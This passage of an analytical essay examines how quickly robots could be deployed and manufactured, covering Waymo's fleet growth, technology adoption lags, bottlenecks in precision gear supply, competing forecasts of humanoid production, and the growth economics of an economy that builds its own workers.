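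All these numbers come from the company's own tests, on tasks it chose. Tests by outsiders, in rooms and with objects the company had never seen, would be much stronger evidence. Such tests are becoming easier to run. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers upload data, adapt its models and use them on their own robots.

### Robots that already have jobs

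Robots that are commercially viable today mostly do one kind of work, with people available to help. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's driverless taxis, which get guidance from remote operators in unfamiliar situations, and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million packages, but they still drop one a few times an hour, and a person has to help.

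Both companies combine AI with older engineering methods, such as calculating a safe path for an arm from geometry. Engineers can test and repair each part of such a system separately, which is hard with one big network. The machines also collect data while they work. Ambi gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years, far more than the teleoperation projects Goldberg describes. Data from handling packages is of little use for teaching a robot to cook or do plumbing, however. Goldberg expects companies to expand from one skill to the next in this way, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them.

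Humanoids are further behind. Figure has placed its Figure 02 robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, according to The Robot Report, but that doesn't show how many parts it handles per shift or how often someone has to step in. According to Scientific American, most humanoids are still learning from human operators or in simulators. A factory has used boxes assembled by Physical Intelligence's robots for real packaging. This is better evidence of useful work than a video, but it covers one task and relies on one company's account.

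Insiders disagree widely about how long the rest will take. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, called it a "few-years-away problem", while Brooks expects humanoids to take more than a decade. Sergey Levine, one of the researchers behind Physical Intelligence's models, declined to guess when systems based on the newest one would be ready for real-world use, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. But he said progress had been faster than he expected a couple of years earlier.

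These forecasts mostly assume that people will keep doing the research and helping robots that get stuck. An AI that could do every remote job could take over much of that work. It could guide a stuck driverless taxi at any hour, judge thousands of practice attempts from video and write better control software. But it couldn't pick up the package that Ambi's machine dropped unless another robot nearby could.

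## From a demonstration to wide availability

A new robot skill goes through five steps before it is widely used: a demonstration, dependable performance, volume production, installation in workplaces, and access for many buyers. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot has finished the first step and is partway through the second. AI could shorten all five steps, but by very different amounts.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
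|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Research, programming, practice in simulation | Trials on real machines |
| Dependable performance | Finding faults in recordings, writing fixes | Enough real use to show that failures are rare |
| Volume production | Design, planning, purchasing | Building factories and making parts |
| Installation | Floor plans, software, instructions for staff | Wiring, safety checks, practice for the staff |
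| Wide access | Cheaper designs, remote diagnosis of faults | Trust, insurance, new laws, local repair shops |

Dependable performance takes longest to prove when failures are rare but serious. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance that it gets through *n* attempts without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, its makers need a perfect run so long that this chance drops to 5%, which works out as

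*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

Showing that a laundry robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 successful folds in a row. At 200 seconds per fold, one robot could do that in a week. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car does better would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's driverless taxis covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate, 300 million miles would take just over two years, and a major software change would partly restart the count.

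AI can find many faults earlier by searching recordings and running simulations, but a simulation leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of. A bigger fleet helps more, since ten times as many cars cover a given distance in a tenth of the time.

Installation and access depend more on people. An AI could plan a new packing line overnight, but an electrician would still have to wire it, and somebody would have to agree to pay if the line injured a worker. Insurers can't price that risk well until they have seen some accidents.

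The steps also overlap. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on how AI spreads, describes a loop in which developers need feedback from real use to improve the underlying technology. A company that tried to perfect its robot in the laboratory first might never finish, so companies put imperfect machines to work and fix them as they go. Adding up the five delays would therefore overstate the total.

### When a software update replaces manufacturing

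Updating the software on robots already in use could increase physical capability faster than any factory could by building new ones. Suppose a company has sold a million robots with cameras, arms and an internet connection, and it sends them all a much better controller overnight. The next day, a million machines can do jobs they couldn't do before. The company still has to show that the new skills are dependable, and customers have to allow them, but the robots are already built and most of the installation is done.

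A company can also withdraw an ability from a whole fleet at once. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Access returned only gradually, although the cars were already on the road.

An update to today's machines would add little physical labor. Factories have about 5.1 million industrial arms. If every one worked around the clock at a human pace, they would put in as many hours as 21 million people working 40 hours a week. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that billions of people do physical work, so even this would add only about 1%. The gain would be smaller still because many of the arms are already in use.

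Most existing robot arms couldn't use a general controller, since they have no cameras and often only one tool, such as a welding torch. Somebody would have to add cameras, a gripper and a link to a computer that could run the model. The arm would still be in the same place, often behind a fence because it can't tell when a person is in the way. If one arm in ten were suitable, which is only a guess, an update would reach about 500,000 arms, fewer than the roughly 570,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate manufacturers make each year.

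There are far more drones and wheeled robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. They don't estimate how many are in use, but if production has grown at the rates they give and each machine lasts three years, there would be nearly 40 million drones and a little over 80 million wheeled robots in use. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which would still need arms to pick things up, however good their software. Drones would gain more from better software because it already controls their motors and they usually have a camera. It could let them inspect roofs or power lines without a pilot, but few can pick anything up.

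The world also has more than a billion cars and trucks, but most lack the cameras and electronically controlled steering that a software driver would need. Tesla's several million cars are the main exception. A software update today could therefore let AI do a lot of flying and watching, perhaps a good deal of driving, but very little manual work. That would change if companies sold millions of robots with cameras and spare computing power before the AI to run them well was ready.

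Such a fleet would also be a target. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, generally argues that AI will spread slowly, but in May 2026 they acknowledged that attackers can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Attackers who broke into a robot maker's update system could use machines that other people had already bought and installed.

### What happened with self-driving cars

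In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert. None got much further than seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course.

It took another fifteen years to turn this into a service. In October 2020 Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk had predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a driverless taxi fleet in some regions by 2020, according to Brookings' *Autonomous vehicles as a killer app for AI*. On real streets, developers had to handle a great many unusual situations that a desert course doesn't have, such as cyclists and roadworks.

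By September 1, 2026, Waymo ran commercial driverless services in 13 metropolitan areas. The company doesn't publish exact fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

In California, Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, or about 24 a day for each car, according to Hubbard's analysis of the regulator's data. At that rate, a national fleet of 3,600 cars, Bloomberg's minimum, would complete roughly 600,000 rides a week. Herger asks in a headline whether Waymo gives four million rides a month, or about 930,000 a week. That would require 37 rides a day from each of the 3,600 cars, so the figure looks high unless the fleet is much larger.

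California rides were up 50% on a year earlier, a rate that would double them about every 20 months. But in the third quarter Waymo drove 18% more miles than in the second and gave 3% fewer rides, and nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that Waymo may still have been recovering from the freeway pause.

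Waymo's remote staff had to assist about once every 200 miles, and this rate didn't improve between the two quarters. If the rate stays flat, a fleet that drives ten times as far will need ten times as much assistance.

Expanding into new territory has become much quicker. California's regulator approved a large expansion in August 2026. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about a sixth of the area in Herger's list from eight weeks earlier. This kind of expansion is partly like a software update, because the same cars can serve more streets.

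Public fear slowed adoption less than surveys suggested. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes* cites an older survey by the motoring organisation AAA, in which over 70% of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. A service can grow for years by serving the others, and some of the fearful drivers may change their minds after a friend has tried it.

### Why adoption could take decades

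In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They compare AI to electricity and describe four stages, each with its own limit on speed: inventors find new methods, companies turn these into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

Most of those limits lie outside the AI, so making the AI smarter doesn't remove them. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. It also warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

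In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention. He gives self-driving as an example. His example for the last stage is the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

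In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They inferred the adoption dates from the curve of each technology's use in each country. As Comin and Hobijn (2008) explain in the working version of the paper, this curve bends most in its early years, so its shape shows how long ago adoption began.

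Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Newer technologies spread faster. The average lag was 39 years for cars, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks.

Part of that speed-up depends on the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and get 37 years, but they count 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, after engineers had done most of the development. Driverless taxis would be 21 years old if counted from the 2005 race and six if counted from the first public service.

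The averages also reflect when a technology reaches a typical country, not when it reaches the first adopters. For cars, a tenth of the countries had lags of 12 years or less. An industrial explosion could start in a single large economy, so the earliest adopters' lags matter more than the average. But these lags only measure the time until a country starts using a technology, which can take many more years to become common there.

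### Why Binder expects a shorter delay

Binder accepts that adoption takes time, but he expects AI workers to arrive more like skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Cars needed roads, filling stations and people who could drive. A skilled worker can walk into an existing firm, use its tools and ask questions. If AI could do the same, the AI, rather than its employer, would do most of the learning. It could also help rewrite procedures and retrain staff.

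Binder says the comparison fits software best and robots less well. A human electrician already has hands, a licence and established legal rules for handling their mistakes, while a robot electrician needs a factory to build it and a law that lets it work. But a firm that builds a new factory for robots has no old shafts and belts to work around, and no staff who must change their habits.

His second argument is that slow adoption would delay rapid growth without preventing it. He considers a few extra years negligible because nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That reasoning holds for a delay of a few years, but not for a 41-year lag.

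A delay that recurs with every round of growth matters more than one that happens once. Suppose an automated economy doubles every year, so that it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. If slow adoption postpones the start by five years, that growth takes fifteen years, and every later milestone also comes five years late. If instead the economy starts on time but every new round of factories waits six months for permits, each doubling takes eighteen months. The first thousandfold again takes fifteen years, but the next takes another fifteen instead of ten. Trust and training are mostly one-time delays, while permits and site work can delay every new factory.

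*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that wouldn't show that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from chatbots, but it isn't evidence that later effects will be fast.

### Which side self-driving supports

The fifteen years between the desert race and the Phoenix service are a strong reason not to expect millions of robot housekeepers soon after a robot first folds a shirt. They are weaker evidence against Binder's argument, because most of that time went into making the software drive well enough. He assumes an AI that can already learn a job about as well as a person, and people learn to drive in months. If even such an AI needed years of field trials to become dependable, Narayanan's point about learning by doing would apply to it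 too.

The period since 2020 is a better test of adoption itself, although Waymo was still improving the software. Six years after opening to the public, the service had a few thousand cars in a country with hundreds of millions. That is slow for a product that works, especially since carmakers could already mass-produce the vehicle and the roads were in place. Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving project, has argued that widespread adoption could take 30 to 50 years, according to Brookings. The current fleet is too small to prove him wrong. But if rides doubled every 20 months, they would grow about 60-fold in ten years, much faster than he expected.

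Driverless cars are also unusually hard to deploy. They share the road with strangers who never agreed to the risk, and one mistake can kill them. A factory owner can fence off a robot, run it slowly and throw away the bad parts. Delays of a few years therefore seem plausible for factories and mines designed around machines, which are mainly what Binder's industrial explosion requires. Much longer delays seem plausible for robots that work among the public.

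## How fast robots could be manufactured

Once robots can do most manual jobs reliably, factories still have to make enough of them. In an April 2026 study for Epoch AI, an AI research institute, Denain and Rivière estimated how long this might take. They assume that robots suddenly become good enough to replace many workers, so buyers want as many as they can get and funding does not limit production. They also assume that people still design, build and run the factories, leaving out superintelligent managers and, for the most part, robots that build robots.

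### What factories make now

Denain and Rivière estimated production for five kinds of robot, and worked out the doubling times from growth between 2022 and 2025:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
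| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable for forecasting, because it's much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. If the number of humanoids kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach about 75 million in 2031, but Denain and Rivière call this much more speculative than their other projections. They trust the quadruped trend more. Companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security, and the cheapest Chinese models now cost about $1,600.

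Production of robotic arms may be speeding up again. Chinese factories made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. That is more than Denain and Rivière's figure for the whole world in 2025, so the Chinese statistics probably cover more kinds of machine. But at 29% growth a year, production would double in under three years instead of eight.

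Humanoid production has also kept growing fast. The market research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which is a doubling roughly every seven months.

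Other counts differ a lot. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The committee may be counting machines that the others leave out. Bank of America had projected 90,000 for the full year, according to Fortune (2026), which would require more than 50,000 in the last quarter.

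Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint's first-half count. AgiBot shipped around 9,700 in those six months and has made 20,000 robots in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree's prospectus lists over 5,500 humanoids for 2025, or 32.4% of the world total, according to Kiến Thức's *Unitree lên sàn bùng nổ* (2026). That implies a world total of about 17,000, close to Denain and Rivière's 16,000.

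### Who buys humanoids

Based on Counterpoint's market shares, AgiBot shipped about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, slightly below its quarterly average earlier in the year, and Unitree shipped about 4,200. A third Chinese company, UBTech, accounted for about half of the growth in shipments, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for receptions, guided tours and exhibitions.

Much of the remaining demand is also for display or research. According to ITHome, robots that serve or guide the public accounted for most of the quarter's growth, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree's customers mostly buy a few robots at a time for research and entertainment. Companies are still testing whether humanoids are worth having in factories and warehouses.

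More encouragingly, Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of first-half shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, though the commercial category may well include robots that greet shoppers. Chinese regulators have slowed stock market listings by humanoid makers while they check whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. Unitree's third-quarter filing shows that revenue rose 70% but profit fell 17%, after the company more than tripled its research spending.

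AgiBot has proposed measuring robots' useful work by multiplying the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their productivity, according to UDN's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占* (2026). A robot that stands in a lobby all day would add little to this total, but it counts as one unit in shipment figures. The 2026 shipment figures are therefore good evidence that Chinese companies can make tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but weak evidence that anyone needs millions of the current models.

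### What sudden demand has done to production before

To estimate what would happen if buyers did need millions, Denain and Rivière looked at past cases in which demand for a complex product suddenly rose. In their comparison, a figure of 2.8 means that factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x |
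| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1x | 1.7x |

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor increased 1.4- to 2.2-fold. Quadruped production doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The same increase would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so production would double every five to seven months. They give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds, and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

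The range excludes the largest and smallest changes. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry, with US government funding. Small drones are the product most like a robot. Their growth factor rose by only about 1.2 times, although Ukraine's suppliers started in workshops and reached over two million drones a year.

It's hard to know whether wartime production is a good comparison. A government at war can order a car company to make tanks, which no buyer of robots can do. But a machine that replaced a worker at a fraction of the cost might attract far more money than any of these products did.

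### How long the factories take

Output can't rise much above its existing trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting a car plant is quicker. Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

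The study bases its estimate of the factory space needed to make humanoids on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. Agility's target for the plant is 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière assume that 6,000 is more realistic. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet. They compare this to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

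China or the United States could find that many workers. The figure for floor space is less certain, because RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, at most a twelfth of the output the calculation assumes.

### Why the gears would run out first

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's knee has to move slowly and lift a lot of weight. A *reducer* is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that lowers speed and raises torque. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with nearly 100 times the torque, so a small, light motor can lift a heavy leg. The gears have to fit precisely because a little looseness in the shoulder becomes a larger error at the hand.

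A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly simple design, which includes six planetary gearboxes for joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary gearboxes and two million cycloidal reducers of the necessary precision each year. Either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids of this design a year.

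That is about 30 times the 2025 output, but it assumes that no reducers go to other machines. Building 750,000 quadrupeds a year would by itself use up all the planetary gearboxes.

The next limits are well above this one. Existing supplies of torque sensors, and of the encoders that measure a joint's position, would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Ordinary parts would hardly limit production. For example, a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras factories already make.

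Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Warehouse robots probably don't need such hands, since simple grippers can handle most boxes. *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, a late-2026 overview in the Argentine newspaper La Opinión, reports that Tesla and Figure already have trouble getting enough high-performance actuators and sensors.

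Suppliers could expand, because reducers can be made without clean rooms and need accuracy only to micrometres, rather than the nanometres computer chips require. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans. If demand suddenly rose, they think it could grow by 10 to 30 times.

### A demand shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where capable robots arrive at the end of 2027. They assume that growth in humanoid production will by then have slowed to a doubling every nine months, with output at about 200,000 a year. Recent shipments are consistent with this, since the rate in the third quarter of 2026 was about 64,000 a year and would have to double roughly every ten months to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

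Production that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the shock multiplied this rate by 1.4 to 2.2, as in the historical cases, production would grow 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. At that pace, 200,000 robots would become 9 to 34 million in three years, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

But companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of fast growth. Two years at the same rates gives 2.5 to 6 million. The lost year therefore explains most of the difference between the historical estimate and Denain and Rivière's lower final one, and the supply of reducers limits the highest figures. They estimate the following yearly production rates for the end of 2030:

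| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production could increase faster because makers can start without purpose-built factories, and because propellers, the part most likely to run short, are much easier to make than reducers.

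The International Data Corporation (as reported by Kiến Thức) and Smart Analytics Global both expect humanoid shipments of around half a million in 2030, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Even the low end of Denain and Rivière's scenario is higher than these forecasts, which seem to describe a market that keeps growing without a sudden jump in what robots can do.

Ten million humanoids working around the clock at a human pace would put in as many hours as 42 million full-time workers. That would still be a small addition to the world's labour, since billions of people do physical work. Production at that rate would have to continue for many years, or keep growing, before robots did most physical work.

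### A billion robots a year from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates a figure about a hundred times higher, a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours writing in a personal capacity, compares robots with cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. That is the weight of 1.7 billion robots at 80 kilograms each. Todd assumes that half of this capacity would remain after car factories were converted to make robots, and rounds the result to a billion.

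He thinks buyers would want that many. Mass production could cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to $10,000. A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add a few cents.

Todd started from production of about 10,000 humanoids a year, so production would have to grow tenfold every year to reach a billion in five years. Even synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, grew less than half that fast. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, one reader suggested that American production of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in one or two years early in the war, then roughly doubled each year. Todd agreed that tenfold growth for five years "sounds like a lot".

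Weight is also a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A car is mostly large, simple parts, while a humanoid has dozens of precise joints in a body that weighs as much as a person. Based on Denain and Rivière's count, a billion humanoids would need about 2,000 times as many planetary gearboxes and cycloidal reducers as the world now makes. In their most optimistic case, production expands 30-fold. Todd does warn that a part such as a sensor could become the bottleneck, and he mentions a suggestion that the batteries would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

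Some objections matter less. One reader pointed out that people would still want cars, but Todd's method would give about half a billion robots even if carmakers converted only half their factories. Another reader expected maintenance to cost far more than Todd allowed, because a car driven 20 hours a day would wear out several engines and transmissions in three years. That would make robots less attractive, though probably still cheaper than workers in rich countries.

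Todd thinks the increase would take much longer if robot makers couldn't use car factories. If the number doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, it would take about 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* similarly expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots in use. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the process two to ten times faster than in the past, but gives no calculation.

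### The robot build-up in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, depicts superintelligent AI directing the whole manufacturing effort. In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive most rules and AI plans production. People move there for high pay and take detailed instructions from AI through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month.

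In AI 2027, production reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2028. How remarkable that is depends on what counts as a robot. The world already makes more than four million drones and wheeled robots a month, mostly simple ones. If the million are as complex as humanoids, production would be 12 million a year, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider possible two years later, at the end of 2030. To reach that rate by the end of 2028, production would have to grow 60-fold in one year from their figure of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027.

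A growth rate like that requires much faster construction and a 24-fold increase in reducers, unless the AI designs robots that need fewer of them. The scenario's notes assume that factories convert about five times as fast as in the Second World War, and describe this as a reasonable but very uncertain guess. Better planning could prevent a lot of waiting and rework. It is much less clear that it could also make machine tools arrive five times sooner, since toolmakers would have to expand first.

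AI 2027 also estimates that the robot economy in the zones would double in about a year if the zones had to supply themselves, and faster while they could buy from the rest of the world. Its main evidence is that Tesla's Shanghai factory probably weighs less than a million tons and makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year. That comparison leaves out the mines, steel mills and parts makers that supply the factory, which a self-sufficient zone would also have to copy.

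The estimates differ mainly in which obstacles they remove:

| Estimate | Yearly production | Growth needed | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, clearly achievable | 1.5–3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 | 2 to 2.5x a year from 200,000 | Strong demand and plenty of money |
| Denain and Rivière, plausible | 5–10 million humanoids by the end of 2030 | 3 to 3.7x a year from 200,000 | Also a rapid expansion of reducer supply |
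| Todd | About 1 billion within five years | 10x a year from 10,000 | Car factories can switch, and parts keep up |
| AI 2027 | 12 million by the end of 2028 | 60x in one year from 200,000, if the robots are as complex as humanoids | Superintelligent planning, few rules, very fast construction |

### Tesla's converted car line

Tesla is now trying a small version of what Todd describes. It stopped making two older car models at its Fremont plant in California in early May 2026, cleared the line in 46 days and announced on October 21 that production of its Optimus humanoid had begun there. The conversion took slightly less time than Denain and Rivière's range of six to ten months for American car plants, but starting a line is much easier than running it at full speed.

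Tesla's second-quarter filing listed both its Optimus production lines, in California and Texas, as "Construction". Its third-quarter update listed the California line, in Fremont, as in initial ramp-up and the Texas line as still under construction, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Tesla didn't disclose how many robots it had made.

The large numbers in the news are targets. Musk wants to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*, 2026) and eventually ten million a year in Texas. The 2027 target is just over a million a year, five times what Denain and Rivière assume for the whole world at that date. If each Optimus used as many large reducers as their simple design, meeting that target would take about twice the current world supply.

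Musk expects a slow start. He said on a Tesla earnings call, according to AllMind's transcript, that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. The hands are still the hardest part to design, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect training data, and doesn't expect to deliver any to outside companies until the end of 2027.

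## How fast an economy that builds its own workers could grow

Denain and Rivière's forecasts for robot production assume that people build and run the factories. If robots did that work too, each batch could help build the next, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. The limit would then be how quickly factories, mines and power stations could produce what is needed to build more of them.

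### Why a fixed workforce limits growth

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year with capital worth 300 units, and 6% of that capital wears out every year. Replacing it takes 18 units a year. If the capital doubles but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only about 32% (using the earlier production function, with an exponent of 0.4 for capital), because nobody is free to work the extra machines. Replacing worn-out capital then takes 36 units a year.

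Each further doubling of capital again raises output by 32% but doubles the number of machines that need replacing. Even if nobody consumed anything, output would stop growing at about 3.1 times its original level, because all of it would go to replacing worn-out machines.

In standard economic theory, rich countries get past this ceiling through new ideas, which let the same workers produce more. Binder points out that an economy able to manufacture workers could keep growing without new ideas. If it doubled its robots along with its other capital, output would double to 200 and replacement to 36, leaving the same share of output for expansion.

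People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If companies could buy workers along with machines, they would have reason to invest much more.

In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, the economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Automating research too would speed this up, but automating research alone might not be enough to have the same effect. They are less sure whether wages would rise or fall, because output would grow very rapidly while workers' share of it shrank.

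### How quickly one robot pays for itself

Suppose a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. If it works all 8,760 hours of the year, it produces about $263,000 of value and pays for itself in about six weeks.

The $30,000 is Binder's guess at the price under mass production. He says humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though small ones are much cheaper. At $100,000, the payback time would be 20 weeks. The calculation also leaves out repairs and assumes that the robot works as fast as a person.

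If production needed only robots, and all their earnings went to buying more robots, their number would double in about four weeks. But a robot earns $30 an hour only if it has the equipment and materials for its job. A robot that tends a lathe can earn the price of a second robot in six weeks, but the second will earn almost nothing until somebody builds another lathe and provides a building, metal and electricity.

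The $30-an-hour wage comes from an economy in which workers are scarce. Once robots were plentiful, an extra one would be worth much less than that, and lathes, buildings and power would be scarce instead. The six-week figure is therefore good evidence that companies would want to buy robots, but very little evidence of how fast the whole economy could double.

### Forethought's two estimates of about a year

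In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar used two rough methods to estimate how fast robots could double with today's physical technology. They prefer the one that compares the value of a factory with the value of what it makes in a year. A factory worth $1 billion could, in principle, produce its own replacement in one year if it made $1 billion of new capital a year, or in two years if it made $500 million a year.

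They write that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency that compiles the national accounts. Both figures must be in trillions. FRED's *Private fixed investment*, a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database that reproduces the bureau's figures, shows that American firms invested $124 billion in manufacturing buildings in 2022 alone. A capital stock of $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 16% of the $33.7 trillion that FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* gives for all private nonresidential capital that year. The error doesn't change the result, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures.

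Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about 2.1 years, and Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the doubling time. Strictly, it is a payback time. The two would be equal if manufacturers stored all their new machines for 2.1 years and then switched them on together. If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the machines built in the first month help to build the ones in the second. Capital then grows at a continuous rate of 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. In general, with continuous reinvestment and no wear,

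doubling time = 0.693 × payback time

Wear lengthens the doubling time again. According to Binder, equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4%. If the capital is half equipment and half buildings, it loses about 9% a year. That cuts the growth rate to 0.39 and gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years, so the two corrections mostly cancel.

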